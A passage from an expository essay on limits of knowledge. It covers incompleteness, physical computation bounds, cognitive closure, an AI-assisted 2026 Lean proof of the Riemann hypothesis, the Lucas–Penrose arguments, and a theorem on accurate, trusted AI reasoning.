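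4. T proves "A or B" exactly when T with "not A" proves B. The program would therefore determine everything that T with "not A" proves.
5. T with "not A" is consistent, because T cannot prove A. But no program can determine everything that a consistent system with basic arithmetic proves, because we could use it to build a version of Rosser's program R that always stops, which leads to a contradiction. So there is no such bound.

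The philosopher George Boolos gave a concrete example in "A Curious Inference" (1987). Its first three premises define a function f on the positive whole numbers:

- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

The first row, f(1, x), is 2x, the second is 2ˣ, and the third is a tower of x twos, so f(3, 4) is 65,536. Two more premises are that 1 has some property D, and that if x has D, so does x + 1. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D.

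One can get from 1 to f(5, 5) by adding 1 often enough. First-order logic, which can generalise about numbers but not about their properties, has proofs of this that are somewhat shorter than adding 1 step by step, but Boolos showed that every one contains more symbols than the value of an exponential tower of 65,536 twos. Second-order logic can also generalise about properties, and a proof of about a page shows that f never leads outside the numbers reachable from 1 by adding 1, so f(5, 5) must be among them. A person can therefore see in minutes that f(5, 5) can be reached, while a machine restricted to first-order logic with these premises could never write out a proof, however fast it was.

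### What brute force could ever do

Physics limits how fast a system with a given amount of energy can compute. In 1962 Hans Bremermann estimated that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10⁵⁰ bits per second. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved a more careful bound in 1998. A system whose average energy is E above its lowest possible energy can pass through at most 4E/h clearly distinct states per second, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

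Seth Lloyd applied this limit in 2000 to an "ultimate laptop", a computer that weighs one kilogram and uses all its mass as energy. That energy is mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the laptop could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. It would be as hot as the inside of a nuclear explosion.

In one year the laptop could perform 1.7 × 10⁵⁸ operations. If checking a colouring took only one operation, it could check every colouring of 20 people in that time, but not of 21. For 43 people it would need about 4 × 10²¹³ years. Lloyd estimated that the visible universe could have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang, which is enough to check every colouring of 28 people. A quantum computer could use Grover's algorithm, which searches N possibilities in roughly √N steps. It would need about 10¹³⁶ steps for 43 people, or about 10¹⁰⁹ if it could also treat colourings that differ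 only in who is who as one. The smaller number is within the universe's total but far beyond any machine anyone could build.

For chess, the obstacle is memory rather than speed. The litre-sized laptop whose limits Lloyd calculated could perform one operation for each legal position in about a millionth of a second, but it could store only about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Storing even one bit for each position would take more than 20 trillion such laptops.

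### How much a better method can save

These calculations limit only brute-force search, and other methods can still solve some problems that it can't. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways to colour the pairs among 25 people with two colours, so the ultimate laptop would need about 10³² years to try them all. In 1995, Brendan McKay and Radziszowski used ordinary computers to prove that R(4,5) = 25 without checking every colouring.

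Some problems require enormous amounts of work by any method. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed to play a version of chess perfectly on an n×n board grows exponentially with n for any algorithm. J. M. Robson proved the same for checkers in 1984, but Schaeffer's team still solved the ordinary board. Theorems about growth imply little about how hard a single board or a single Ramsey number is, and a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle the value of R(5,5).

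Whether a problem is within practical reach depends only on the knower's method and resources, and methods can differ greatly. Testing whether a number is prime is one example. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) reports that people knew from the mid-1970s that the problem was in NP, but it was 2002 before three computer scientists found an algorithm that showed it was also in P.

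A superhuman AI would probably gain more here than against any other kind of limit, but nobody can say how much. A theoretical improvement may have little practical value. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October. AI can also find the minimum number of steps a problem needs. Schoolbook multiplication of two n×n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps, and OpenAI claims to have proved that the best possible method takes about n²·²⁵. If that is right, no AI will find a method with a smaller exponent. No such minimum is known for R(5,5), where only the cases of 43, 44 and 45 people remain. An AI might settle them on today's computers if it found a stronger version of Angeltveit and McKay's argument.

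## Limits specific to human minds

A better method might one day settle R(5,5) on ordinary computers. But some philosophers think people could never understand certain answers, whatever methods and machines they had, because human minds cannot form the concepts involved.

### Cognitive closure

Colin McGinn defined cognitive closure in his 1989 article "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property if and only if its procedures for forming concepts cannot extend to grasping that property, and closed to a theory if and only if those procedures cannot extend to understanding it. For example, a mind that could form concepts only of things it had perceived would be closed to electrons, though electrons would still exist.

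Closure is relative to a type of mind. McGinn noted that what is closed to a rat may be open to a monkey, and what is closed to a monkey may be open to us. Something closed to humans may still be easy for another kind of mind. An AI could also be unable to understand something that people understand.

McGinn's main example is the link between the brain and consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that we cannot form a concept of it. Introspection acquaints us with consciousness but not the brain, and the senses do the reverse. He also claims that we will never need to mention consciousness to explain what the senses detect in the brain. The argument's weak point is its assumption that new concepts must stay so close to what we perceive, since physicists developed the concept of curved spacetime, which resembles nothing anyone has seen.

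In the 1970s the linguist Noam Chomsky made a similar distinction between problems and mysteries. Problems are questions that people can tackle with concepts they understand fairly well, even if they haven't found an answer yet, while mysteries remain as obscure as when first asked. Chomsky often compares people to rats, which can learn many mazes but not one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction. He argues that the inborn structure that lets children learn a language so quickly must also put other things out of reach, because a mind suited to some tasks will be unsuited to others.

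This argument makes it likely that humans face some mysteries, but it doesn't identify any. The length of time a question has gone unanswered is a poor guide to whether humans can answer it. In 1850 people understood little more about why children resemble their parents than the ancient Greeks had, but Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866.

Daniel Dennett objected in 1995 that a monkey cannot understand even the question of what an electron is, whereas people understand the questions that supposedly defeat them. This weakens the comparison with animals, but understanding a question does not guarantee being able to understand its answer. A child can understand Goldbach's conjecture without being able to follow a proof of it.

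### How much people can hold in mind

People also have small working memories, slow thoughts and short lives. These limits of capacity differ from closure. Someone who cannot keep a thirty-digit number in her head still has the concept of a number, and she can write it down.

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. But people often rehearse items silently or group them into familiar chunks, as when they remember 1066 as one date instead of four digits. In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments that make both strategies difficult and concluded that adults hold only about four chunks on average, usually between three and five.

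In one such experiment, people see several coloured squares for a tenth of a second. About a second later they see the squares again, with one of them marked, and have to say whether it has changed colour. Suppose that someone remembers K of the N squares, answers correctly when the marked square is one of these, and otherwise guesses. Then

K = N × (H + C − 1),

where H is the proportion of changes she detects and C is the proportion of unchanged squares that she correctly calls unchanged. If there are eight squares and she is right 75% of the time in both cases, she remembers four.

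In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, Halford and colleagues (2005) asked 30 academics, who were used to interpreting such data, to complete descriptions of graphs of made-up results. The graphs showed interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. For instance, people might prefer fresh cake to frozen, but more strongly if it is chocolate than if it is carrot. A reader cannot work out an interaction one variable at a time, so each added variable gives her more to consider at once. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three variables and four. With five, the academics did no better than chance.

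Both findings are about what people can do unaided within seconds or minutes. Years of study can teach people to treat a group of things as one item. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do because they remember familiar groups of pieces, and their advantage nearly disappears when the pieces are placed at random. A theory with thousands of parts can therefore fit into a mind that holds four things at once, if that mind can form concepts that group the parts. Closure would mean being unable to form those concepts.

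### What writing and computers add

Defenders of human understanding reply that people think with help from tools and from each other. Someone who multiplies two ten-digit numbers on paper needs to hold only a few digits in mind at a time. Good notation shortens long thoughts, collaborators divide the work, and computers worked through the cases for S(5).

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that is understandable at all, given enough memory and speed, because a person with enough time, pencils and paper can carry out any computation. But a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. A clerk could follow the rules of a proof-checking program by hand and confirm a theorem without learning why it is true.

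The reply shows that tools can overcome limits of capacity, but it cannot rule out that some things are closed to human minds. With a much better memory, Chomsky's rat could memorize every turn of one prime-number maze. It would still fail if the maze got longer, because it would not have grasped the rule.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI system Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He posted a four-page note and a proof written for the proof assistant Lean, but no ordinary paper. The Lean proof has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, counts around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. At ten seconds a line,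 reading the proof would take one person about 24 years of full-time work.

Many reports also mention a written version of more than 250,000 pages, a figure from Alpöge's note. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he said three days later that he had been joking.

Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one Sergei Stepanov used for an easier relative of the hypothesis, about the number of solutions an equation has in a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution, as x³ has a triple zero at 0. A polynomial has at most as many zeros as its degree, counting repetitions, so if every solution counts m times, the number of solutions is at most the degree divided by m.

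Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge and Claude imitated one with theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts. Alpöge expected the length of this chain to astonish other mathematicians.

### What the checks covered

The day after the announcement, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, published a joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They certified the proof on four grounds:

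1. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and obtained the same raw proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he proved is exactly the one in Mathlib. Without this check, the code could have given a familiar name to an easier claim.
4. Several programs, written by different people in different languages, checked the raw proof and accepted it.

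Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the formal statement matches the real problem, but the joint statement had already confirmed the match. The theorem is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from the negative even numbers, has real part 1/2. As a further check on its meaning, Maier reports that volunteers combined the theorem with earlier formal work to derive an inequality about sums of divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

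The joint statement certifies only the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's code also proves four theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, which describe how primes are distributed in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. Rubinstein checked all five theorems and found no errors. None of them covers the wider families of functions that some mathematicians include in the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

### How far to trust a machine-checked proof

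A person can trust the result without trusting Claude or all 17 million lines, because Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step against fixed rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, but that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in another written separately. In Rubinstein's test, an independent kernel called nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the five results depend. Two other checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. These proofs assume that set theory is sound, and by Gödel's second theorem set theory cannot prove even its own consistency.

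The Association for Human Mathematics objects in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no mathematician can confirm "with full certainty" that the proof is correct. This is true, but it also applies to long proofs by humans. In the 1980s mathematicians announced that they had finished classifying the basic building blocks of finite groups, but a serious gap in the argument remained until 2004. The number theorist James Maynard put his confidence in Alpöge's proof at 98 or 99%.

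Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a manuscript of a rival proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that the manuscript is 940 pages long and, by Masullo's own account, far from ready. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that Vakil later said several people had used AI to find possible errors in it. Although human experts had been reading Masullo's draft for months, its correctness is still much less certain than that of Alpöge's proof.

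The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not accepted either. Its website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The prize rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said in early December that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do.

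### Who understands the proof

Alpöge chose the general approach, but he writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Much of the argument depends on automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, a theory of highly symmetric functions of which he says he has little mastery. In the areas where Claude was the expert, he was paraphrasing its summaries, which he warns "might make zero sense". He presented the complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it, and he intends to learn that mathematics and write up the argument properly.

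Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge using the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. Calegari argued that Alpöge had found the right book and taken it off the shelf, and had not claimed to have written it in the usual sense.

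Others have begun to make the proof easier to study. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released two shorter Lean versions of the same argument. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, and the other has about 76,000. By the next day, six kernels had accepted the 76,000-line version in Rubinstein's test.

Rubinstein has also written a guide in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The 22 November version has 265 pages and deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates, which it proves from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright, so a reader still has to rely on the Lean code for the hardest part.

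### Checking, knowing and understanding

Computers have checked the proof, so people who have good reason to trust those checks can know that the Riemann hypothesis is true. But in the weeks after the announcement, nobody could explain from beginning to end why it is true. Mathematicians had rarely needed to separate knowing that a theorem is true from understanding why, because they usually checked a proof by following its reasoning. Almost all of them already believed the hypothesis, so they cared more about the explanation than the confirmation. "We really wanted to know why it was true," Maynard said.

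The 2026 results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow, separate the three in another way. The prize question is whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI announced a solution in September. Life.ru's *Ответ есть, а объяснения нет*, citing the Financial Times, reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. According to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, humans have not yet verified the solution with the same confidence as the Riemann proof.

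On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a stronger claim, that a fluid can reach infinite speed with nothing pushing it from outside. Their paper is 79 pages, short enough for a specialist to read in full, but the proof depends on a numerical certificate, a file of computed data, that they had not released when Hindustan Times reported on it in late November. Without that file, outsiders could follow the reasoning but could not confirm the conclusion. The Riemann hypothesis is the reverse case, since outsiders can confirm the conclusion but cannot yet follow the reasoning. Buckmaster seems to consider formal checking important. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported in September that he had held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

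A theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another prize problem, had spared him a series of technical difficulties in his own work. He also said he did not know whether anyone understood the proof.

### Closure or only length

Much of the evidence suggests that the Riemann proof is hard to understand mainly because it is long and badly organised. Sernau's team made it more than 200 times shorter in five days. Alpöge admits that the original code is "full of garbage", and he expects that a simpler route will make most of the argument unnecessary. He has not mastered all the theories involved, but other mathematicians know them well. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London regards the proof as largely a human achievement, because the AI relied on structures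 that people had built.

Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003. Although it was a human proof of modest length, other mathematicians still needed about three years to write complete accounts of it.

People might still be closed to the theory as a whole even though they can follow every step of a Lean proof, because understanding a theory also requires seeing why its steps fit together. Even the compact version would fill about 1,900 pages at 40 lines a page. The central reason the proof works might involve more interacting parts than people can consider at once, with no human concept that groups them. Nobody can rule this out yet, but the only evidence for it is that people do not understand the proof now, and its length and age already explain that.

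A short proof of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians could learn, teach and apply to new problems would settle much of the question. It would show that humans can understand why the hypothesis is true, even if nobody ever understood Claude's original argument. Masullo's approach might lead to such a proof, if he can repair it.

If nobody finds a short proof, that will not show closure, because there may not be one. Checking every possible short text would settle whether one exists, but it would take impossibly long. If every proof is enormous, an AI would face the same length. It might cope better with more memory and speed, but that would be a difference in resources, which humans might narrow with better tools or by dividing the proof among many people.

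The best evidence for closure would be a lasting difference in how well people and AI systems can use the proof. Suppose AI systems could apply its central idea to one new problem after another and predict where it would fail. Suppose also that mathematicians, even after years of teaching by those systems and with unlimited notes, could check each result but never make such a prediction themselves. Like the rat that has memorised one maze, they would have learned particular cases without grasping the principle behind them.

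## Whether incompleteness separates human minds from machines

Some philosophers claim that people have an advantage over machines because they can recognise mathematical truths that no machine could prove. Lucas (1961) based this claim on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*. Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

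### Lucas's argument

1. A machine follows definite rules, so some formal system proves every statement of arithmetic that the machine produces.
2. If that system is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, it cannot prove its Gödel sentence, which amounts to "this system does not prove this sentence".
3. We can see that the Gödel sentence is true, because the system indeed does not prove it.
4. We can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so our minds are not that machine.
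5. The same reasoning works for every other machine, so our minds are not machines at all.

Turing had objected in 1950 that outwitting one machine is a petty triumph, since nobody can outwit all machines at once. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which are better. Anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must be able to name one that does everything a mind does, and Lucas claimed he could find a fault in any candidate.

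Programmers could give a machine a rule for adding its own Gödel sentence as an axiom, but Lucas correctly answered that the result is a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Still, as *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) points out, the procedure that turns a description of a system into its Gödel sentence is itself an algorithm. A single program could therefore produce the Gödel sentence of any machine described to it, just as Lucas does. Some of these sentences would be false, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own Gödel sentence. To do better than the program, Lucas would have to know which systems are consistent.

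### Whether we can see that the sentence is true

The philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked step 3 on these grounds. We can see only that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the machine can prove this conditional too. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, argues that if some sound formal system did capture our reasoning, we would be able to prove the conditional but not that the system is consistent. Our ability to follow Gödel's proof is therefore no evidence that we are not machines.

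Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, illustrates how hard it can be to see that a system is consistent with the example of Peano arithmetic plus the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1 statement, so this system is consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether it was, even though anyone could read the axioms. Anyone who could always tell whether a system is consistent could settle every Π1 statement, which no machine can do. An argument that minds are not machines therefore assumes its conclusion if it assumes that people have this ability.

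Human reasoning might also be inconsistent. Lucas admitted that we can call a machine consistent only if we are consistent ourselves. He argued that people's contradictions are mistakes that they correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. But a contradiction can stay hidden for years. The logician Gottlob Frege based arithmetic on axioms that he took to be laws of logic. Bertrand Russell showed him in 1902 that they led to a contradiction, but Frege had not concluded from them that 1 = 2.

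The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes another objection, Paul Benacerraf's 1967 suggestion that the mind may be a machine so complicated that nobody could write down its Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. Even with their help in writing the sentence, we would still need a reason to think it true. Chalmers adds that a program simulating a whole brain would not be a tidy list of axioms whose truth we could check, and that introspection cannot reveal which program we are.

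According to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), most philosophers and logicians find the arguments of Lucas and Penrose unconvincing, but they disagree about what is wrong with them. Putnam's objection seems enough to answer Lucas. Penrose's second argument, from *Shadows of the Mind*, is harder to answer because it does not require anyone to see that a particular system is consistent.

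### Penrose's second argument

Suppose a mathematician comes across a formal system F and wonders whether it captures every method of proof available to people. She calls this possibility "I am F" and reasons as follows:

1. If I am F, then F is sound, because human methods of proof are sound.
2. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound, so if I am F, then F′ is sound too.
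3. So if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. I have just proved step 3 by human methods. If I am F, then F can prove it as well.
5. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so it can go on to prove its own Gödel sentence. No sound system can do that.
6. Therefore I am not F, and the same holds for any other system.

Chalmers considers this argument free of the obvious flaws in earlier ones. He thinks the problem is its assumption that people know their own reasoning to be sound, and he shows that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself. Let B be the sentence "I am never certain of B", and suppose that a reasoner is certain that its certain beliefs contain no contradiction. If it were certain of B, it would be certain that it is certain of B, because it notices its own certainties, and also certain that it is not, because that is what B means. These beliefs would contradict each other,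 so the reasoner concludes that it is never certain of B. But this conclusion is B itself, so the reasoner is now certain of B and has contradicted itself.

This derivation does not assume that the reasoner follows an algorithm, so it also applies to a mind that no computer could simulate. The contradiction in Penrose's argument therefore does not show that people are not machines.

Penrose (1996) replied that a reasoner can safely trust itself if it asserts only Π1 statements. As an example, he imagined a system that asserts every true Π1 statement and nothing else. It can privately recognise that all its assertions are true, and B causes no trouble because B is not a Π1 statement.

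The example is consistent, but it does not justify step 2. F′ proves a statement S whenever F proves "if I am F, then S". To infer that S is true, the mathematician has to trust F about that whole conditional, which is not a Π1 statement even when S is. If she trusts only F's Π1 assertions, she has no reason to think F′ sound. If she trusts F more widely, she again has the kind of self-trust that Chalmers showed to be contradictory.

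Shapiro reaches a similar conclusion in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*. Penrose's argument seems to need notions of truth and knowability that apply to all statements, and these make its premises inconsistent. The usual ways of restricting these notions either break the reasoning or require assumptions that someone who thinks minds are mechanical can reject. Per Lindström had also judged the argument inconclusive in 2001.

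Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018) restates Penrose's argument in a formal theory that allows statements about the truth of other statements about truth, and finds that the argument is invalid there. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* concludes more broadly that no consistent theory permits a straightforward version of the argument. It does find a theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but only by relying on a feature it calls pathological.

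### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He argued that either the human mind exceeds every finite machine in mathematics, or there are mathematical questions that no human mind can ever settle, or possibly both.

He starts by supposing that some machine produces exactly the statements of arithmetic that people could ever prove, and that people can prove only truths. The machine's formal system is then sound, so by the incompleteness theorem it cannot prove some true statement of arithmetic. People cannot prove that statement either, because they can prove only what the machine produces, and they cannot refute it, because it is true.

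"People" here means an idealised human mind with unlimited time and memory. The question is trivial for real people because, as Boyer noted in 1983, any human being produces only finitely many statements in a lifetime, and some program prints exactly those.

Koellner shows how much follows from assumptions that are generous to Lucas and Penrose. The assumptions are that an idealised mind knows the standard axioms of arithmetic and every truth of logic, draws every conclusion that follows from what it knows, knows only truths, and knows what it knows. The logician William Reinhardt derived Gödel's disjunction from these assumptions and a standard theory of truth. He also proved that the mind cannot know of any particular machine "I am that machine".

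But Reinhardt showed that the same assumptions are consistent with the mind being some machine, and in 2000 Timothy Carlson proved that they are also consistent with the mind knowing that it is one, though not which one. So Lucas's conclusion does not follow from these assumptions. Somebody might find a convincing further assumption that supports it, but Koellner's richer theory, which he used for Penrose's second argument, neither proves nor refutes either alternative in the disjunction.

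Koellner also doubts that the idealisation makes sense, since some truths of logic contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020) reports a consensus that Gödel's argument for the disjunction is conclusive, but reports no compelling evidence for or against either alternative. Gödel believed that the mind exceeds every machine and that people can settle every mathematical question, but he did not claim to have proved this.

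If there are questions that no human mind can settle, another reasoner might still settle them. Let H be a formal system that captures everything people could ever prove. People cannot prove that H is consistent, but a reasoner with stronger axioms could, just as ZF proves the consistency of Peano arithmetic. An AI might also identify H by studying human brains and accept that it is consistent because human mathematics has been so reliable. If the AI told people this, they might reasonably believe it, but their evidence would come from outside their own mathematics. The limit would therefore be specific to humans, although there would also be truths that an AI running on ordinary computers could not prove.

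### Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) apply Gödel's and Turing's reasoning to AI systems. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is accurate, and human-level if it has at least some chance of solving each task instance for which a person has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once.

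One of the tasks is to decide whether a program is well-behaved, meaning that it stops on every input. Suppose first that an AI system A always finishes and makes no random choices. We can write a program G that runs A on G's own text. G loops forever if A classifies it as well-behaved, and stops otherwise.

If A declared G well-behaved, G would loop and A would be wrong. So if A is accurate, it never declares G well-behaved, and G stops. A user who trusts A can conclude from this that G is well-behaved, while A has to answer "don't know".

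A more elaborate program, G, covers systems that sometimes run forever or make random choices. G takes a program P and a text T, and first checks whether T is a correct record of A examining P and declaring it well-behaved. If not, G returns 0. If so, G runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns the result with "Not" in front. Checking a record always takes finite time, and G runs P only if A has declared P well-behaved, so G always stops if A is accurate.

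Now suppose that some T records A declaring G itself well-behaved. Given the pair (G, T), G would run itself on (G, T), which would run itself on (G, T) again, and so on forever, so A's declaration would be false. An accurate A therefore has no chance of declaring G well-behaved, even if A tosses coins.

The theorem also applies to questions about whether a program will still be running after a fixed number of steps. Suppose a program uses A to check whether the program itself will still be running after a trillion steps, then stops if A answers yes and otherwise loops. If A answered yes much sooner than that, the program would stop early and A would be wrong. A user who trusts A therefore knows immediately that the program will still be running, while A would need about a trillion steps to give that answer.

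Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for other properties of programs, such as whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful. They also relax the demand for perfect accuracy, requiring only that the probability of A answering "halts" be within 0.25 of the probability that the program halts. A program can run A repeatedly to estimate whether A answers "halts" more than half the time, and then do the opposite. If A always finishes and meets the condition, it can never answer "halts" for this program, even though the program halts with at least 99% probability.

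These proofs are convincing, but the definition of human-level reasoning is very demanding. A system that solved every problem mathematicians care about would fail to meet it because of one program written to defeat the system. A can also prove that if A is accurate, then G is well-behaved. The users differ from A only in assuming that A is accurate, and if they are wrong, their conclusion about G may be wrong too.

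A small change to A is enough to solve G. If A is a language model, for example, a user can give it G with a note explaining that the version of A inside G receives no such note. The model can then correctly answer that G is well-behaved, because G depends only on what A does without the note. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that any improved system has its own version of G, which in this case runs the model with the note included.

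### The same program against a person

The theorem requires A to be a program that G can run, but a similar construction works on people. Suppose that Ann never makes a false claim about programs and that Bob trusts her. A program sends Ann the question "Will this program stop?" and waits an hour. If she replies yes, it loops forever. If she replies anything else, or nothing, it stops. Ann cannot truthfully reply yes, so the program will stop. Bob can easily answer the question correctly and Ann cannot, though both are human.

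Ann can work out silently that the program will stop, as long as she doesn't send that answer. An AI system could do the same if only its final output counts. If a computer can simulate Ann's reasoning, a stricter version of the program can run the simulation and loop if the simulated Ann concludes that the program stops. If Ann is never wrong, she cannot reach that conclusion, but Bob can. Lucas and Penrose would deny that a computer can simulate Ann. If they are right, nobody could write the stricter version, but the version that waits for her reply would still work.

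C. H. Whiteley made the same point against Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it, but anybody else can assert it without difficulty.

A second AI system, B, can correctly judge the program that defeats A, provided that B trusts A and is itself defeated by a different program. A single program can also run both systems and loop if either declares it well-behaved. If both systems are accurate, neither can declare it well-behaved, but a person who trusts both can. If the program also looped when that person, Ann, called it well-behaved, she could not truthfully do so, but a second person, Bob, still could.

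Bob can be certain that Ann is accurate, but Ann cannot, because her certainty would lead to the contradiction that Chalmers derived. Likewise, an AI system cannot be certain of its own accuracy. Ann and an AI system also cannot solve this by vouching for each other. If Ann is certain that everything the AI asserts is true, and knows it asserts that she is accurate, she can infer that she is accurate, which leads to the same contradiction. Diagonal arguments like Gödel's therefore separate any reasoner from an outsider who trusts it, whether each is a person or a machine.

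## How misread limits distort claims about superhuman science

Gödel's theorem does not separate human minds from machines, but some physicists have concluded from it, more broadly, that nobody will ever find a final theory of physics. Other writers have used undecidability or chaos to argue for limits on what a superhuman AI could discover. These arguments start from real limits, but most of them go wrong by applying a theorem to a question that people care about but the theorem does not cover.

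### A final theory of physics

In *Godel and the End of Physics* (2002), the physicist Stephen Hawking explained why he no longer expected an ultimate theory with a finite number of principles. A physical theory is a mathematical model, so if some mathematics is unprovable, some physics may be unpredictable. His example was Goldbach's conjecture, stated as the claim that any even number of wooden blocks can be divided into two piles, neither of which can be arranged in a rectangle. Hawking set this example aside because a finite number of trials gives the answer for any given number of blocks. His main argument was that physicists and their models are part of the universe, so a theory of everything refers to itself, as Gödel's sentence does. He therefore expected such a theory to be inconsistent or incomplete.

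John Conway's Game of Life shows why this does not follow. It is a grid of live and dead cells. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These rules are the complete physics of that world. Yet its patterns can simulate any Turing machine, so no algorithm can determine for every pattern whether it will eventually die out. A creature made of these cells could discover every law of its world, and even store a copy of the laws inside itself, without being able to answer every question about their consequences.

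In his lecture, Hawking also argues, without relying on Gödel, that a region of space can hold only a limited amount of information, because storing information takes energy and too much energy in one place collapses into a black hole. Nobody could therefore store a description of the universe in unlimited detail. This would limit the accuracy of a superhuman AI's predictions too, but it does not prevent anyone from writing down the laws of physics.

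The physicist Freeman Dyson used Gödel's theorem more directly in 2004, arguing that physics must be as inexhaustible as mathematics because its laws include the rules of mathematics. Solomon Feferman replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that a system containing both arithmetic and physics would leave some statements about whole numbers undecided, but its physical laws "could conceivably be complete as such". Martin Davis, in *Re: Freeman Dyson on Inexhaustibility* (2004), called Dyson's inference a confusion, because Gödel's theorem would apply even to a theory that covered all physical phenomena. In *The nature and significance of Gödel’s incompleteness theorems* (2006), Feferman added that, as far as he knew, not even Penrose claimed that the theorem limits the search for new laws of physics.

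Dyson thanked Feferman for explaining why nobody needs Gödel's theorem to see that science is inexhaustible. Feferman's reason was that people have worked out only finitely many consequences of the principles they accept. The same would be true of an AI that had found the final laws, and it would still have most of chemistry and biology to work out.

Sabine Hossenfelder, in Backreaction's *Unpredictability, Undecidability, and Uncomputability* (2020), suggests that physicists who met an undecidable statement could settle it by measurement, or ignore it if it had no observable consequences. This works for facts that a measurement can settle, but not for "this pattern never dies out", which no finite observation can confirm. That claim is about an endless future, though, rather than a missing law of physics.

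### A simulated universe

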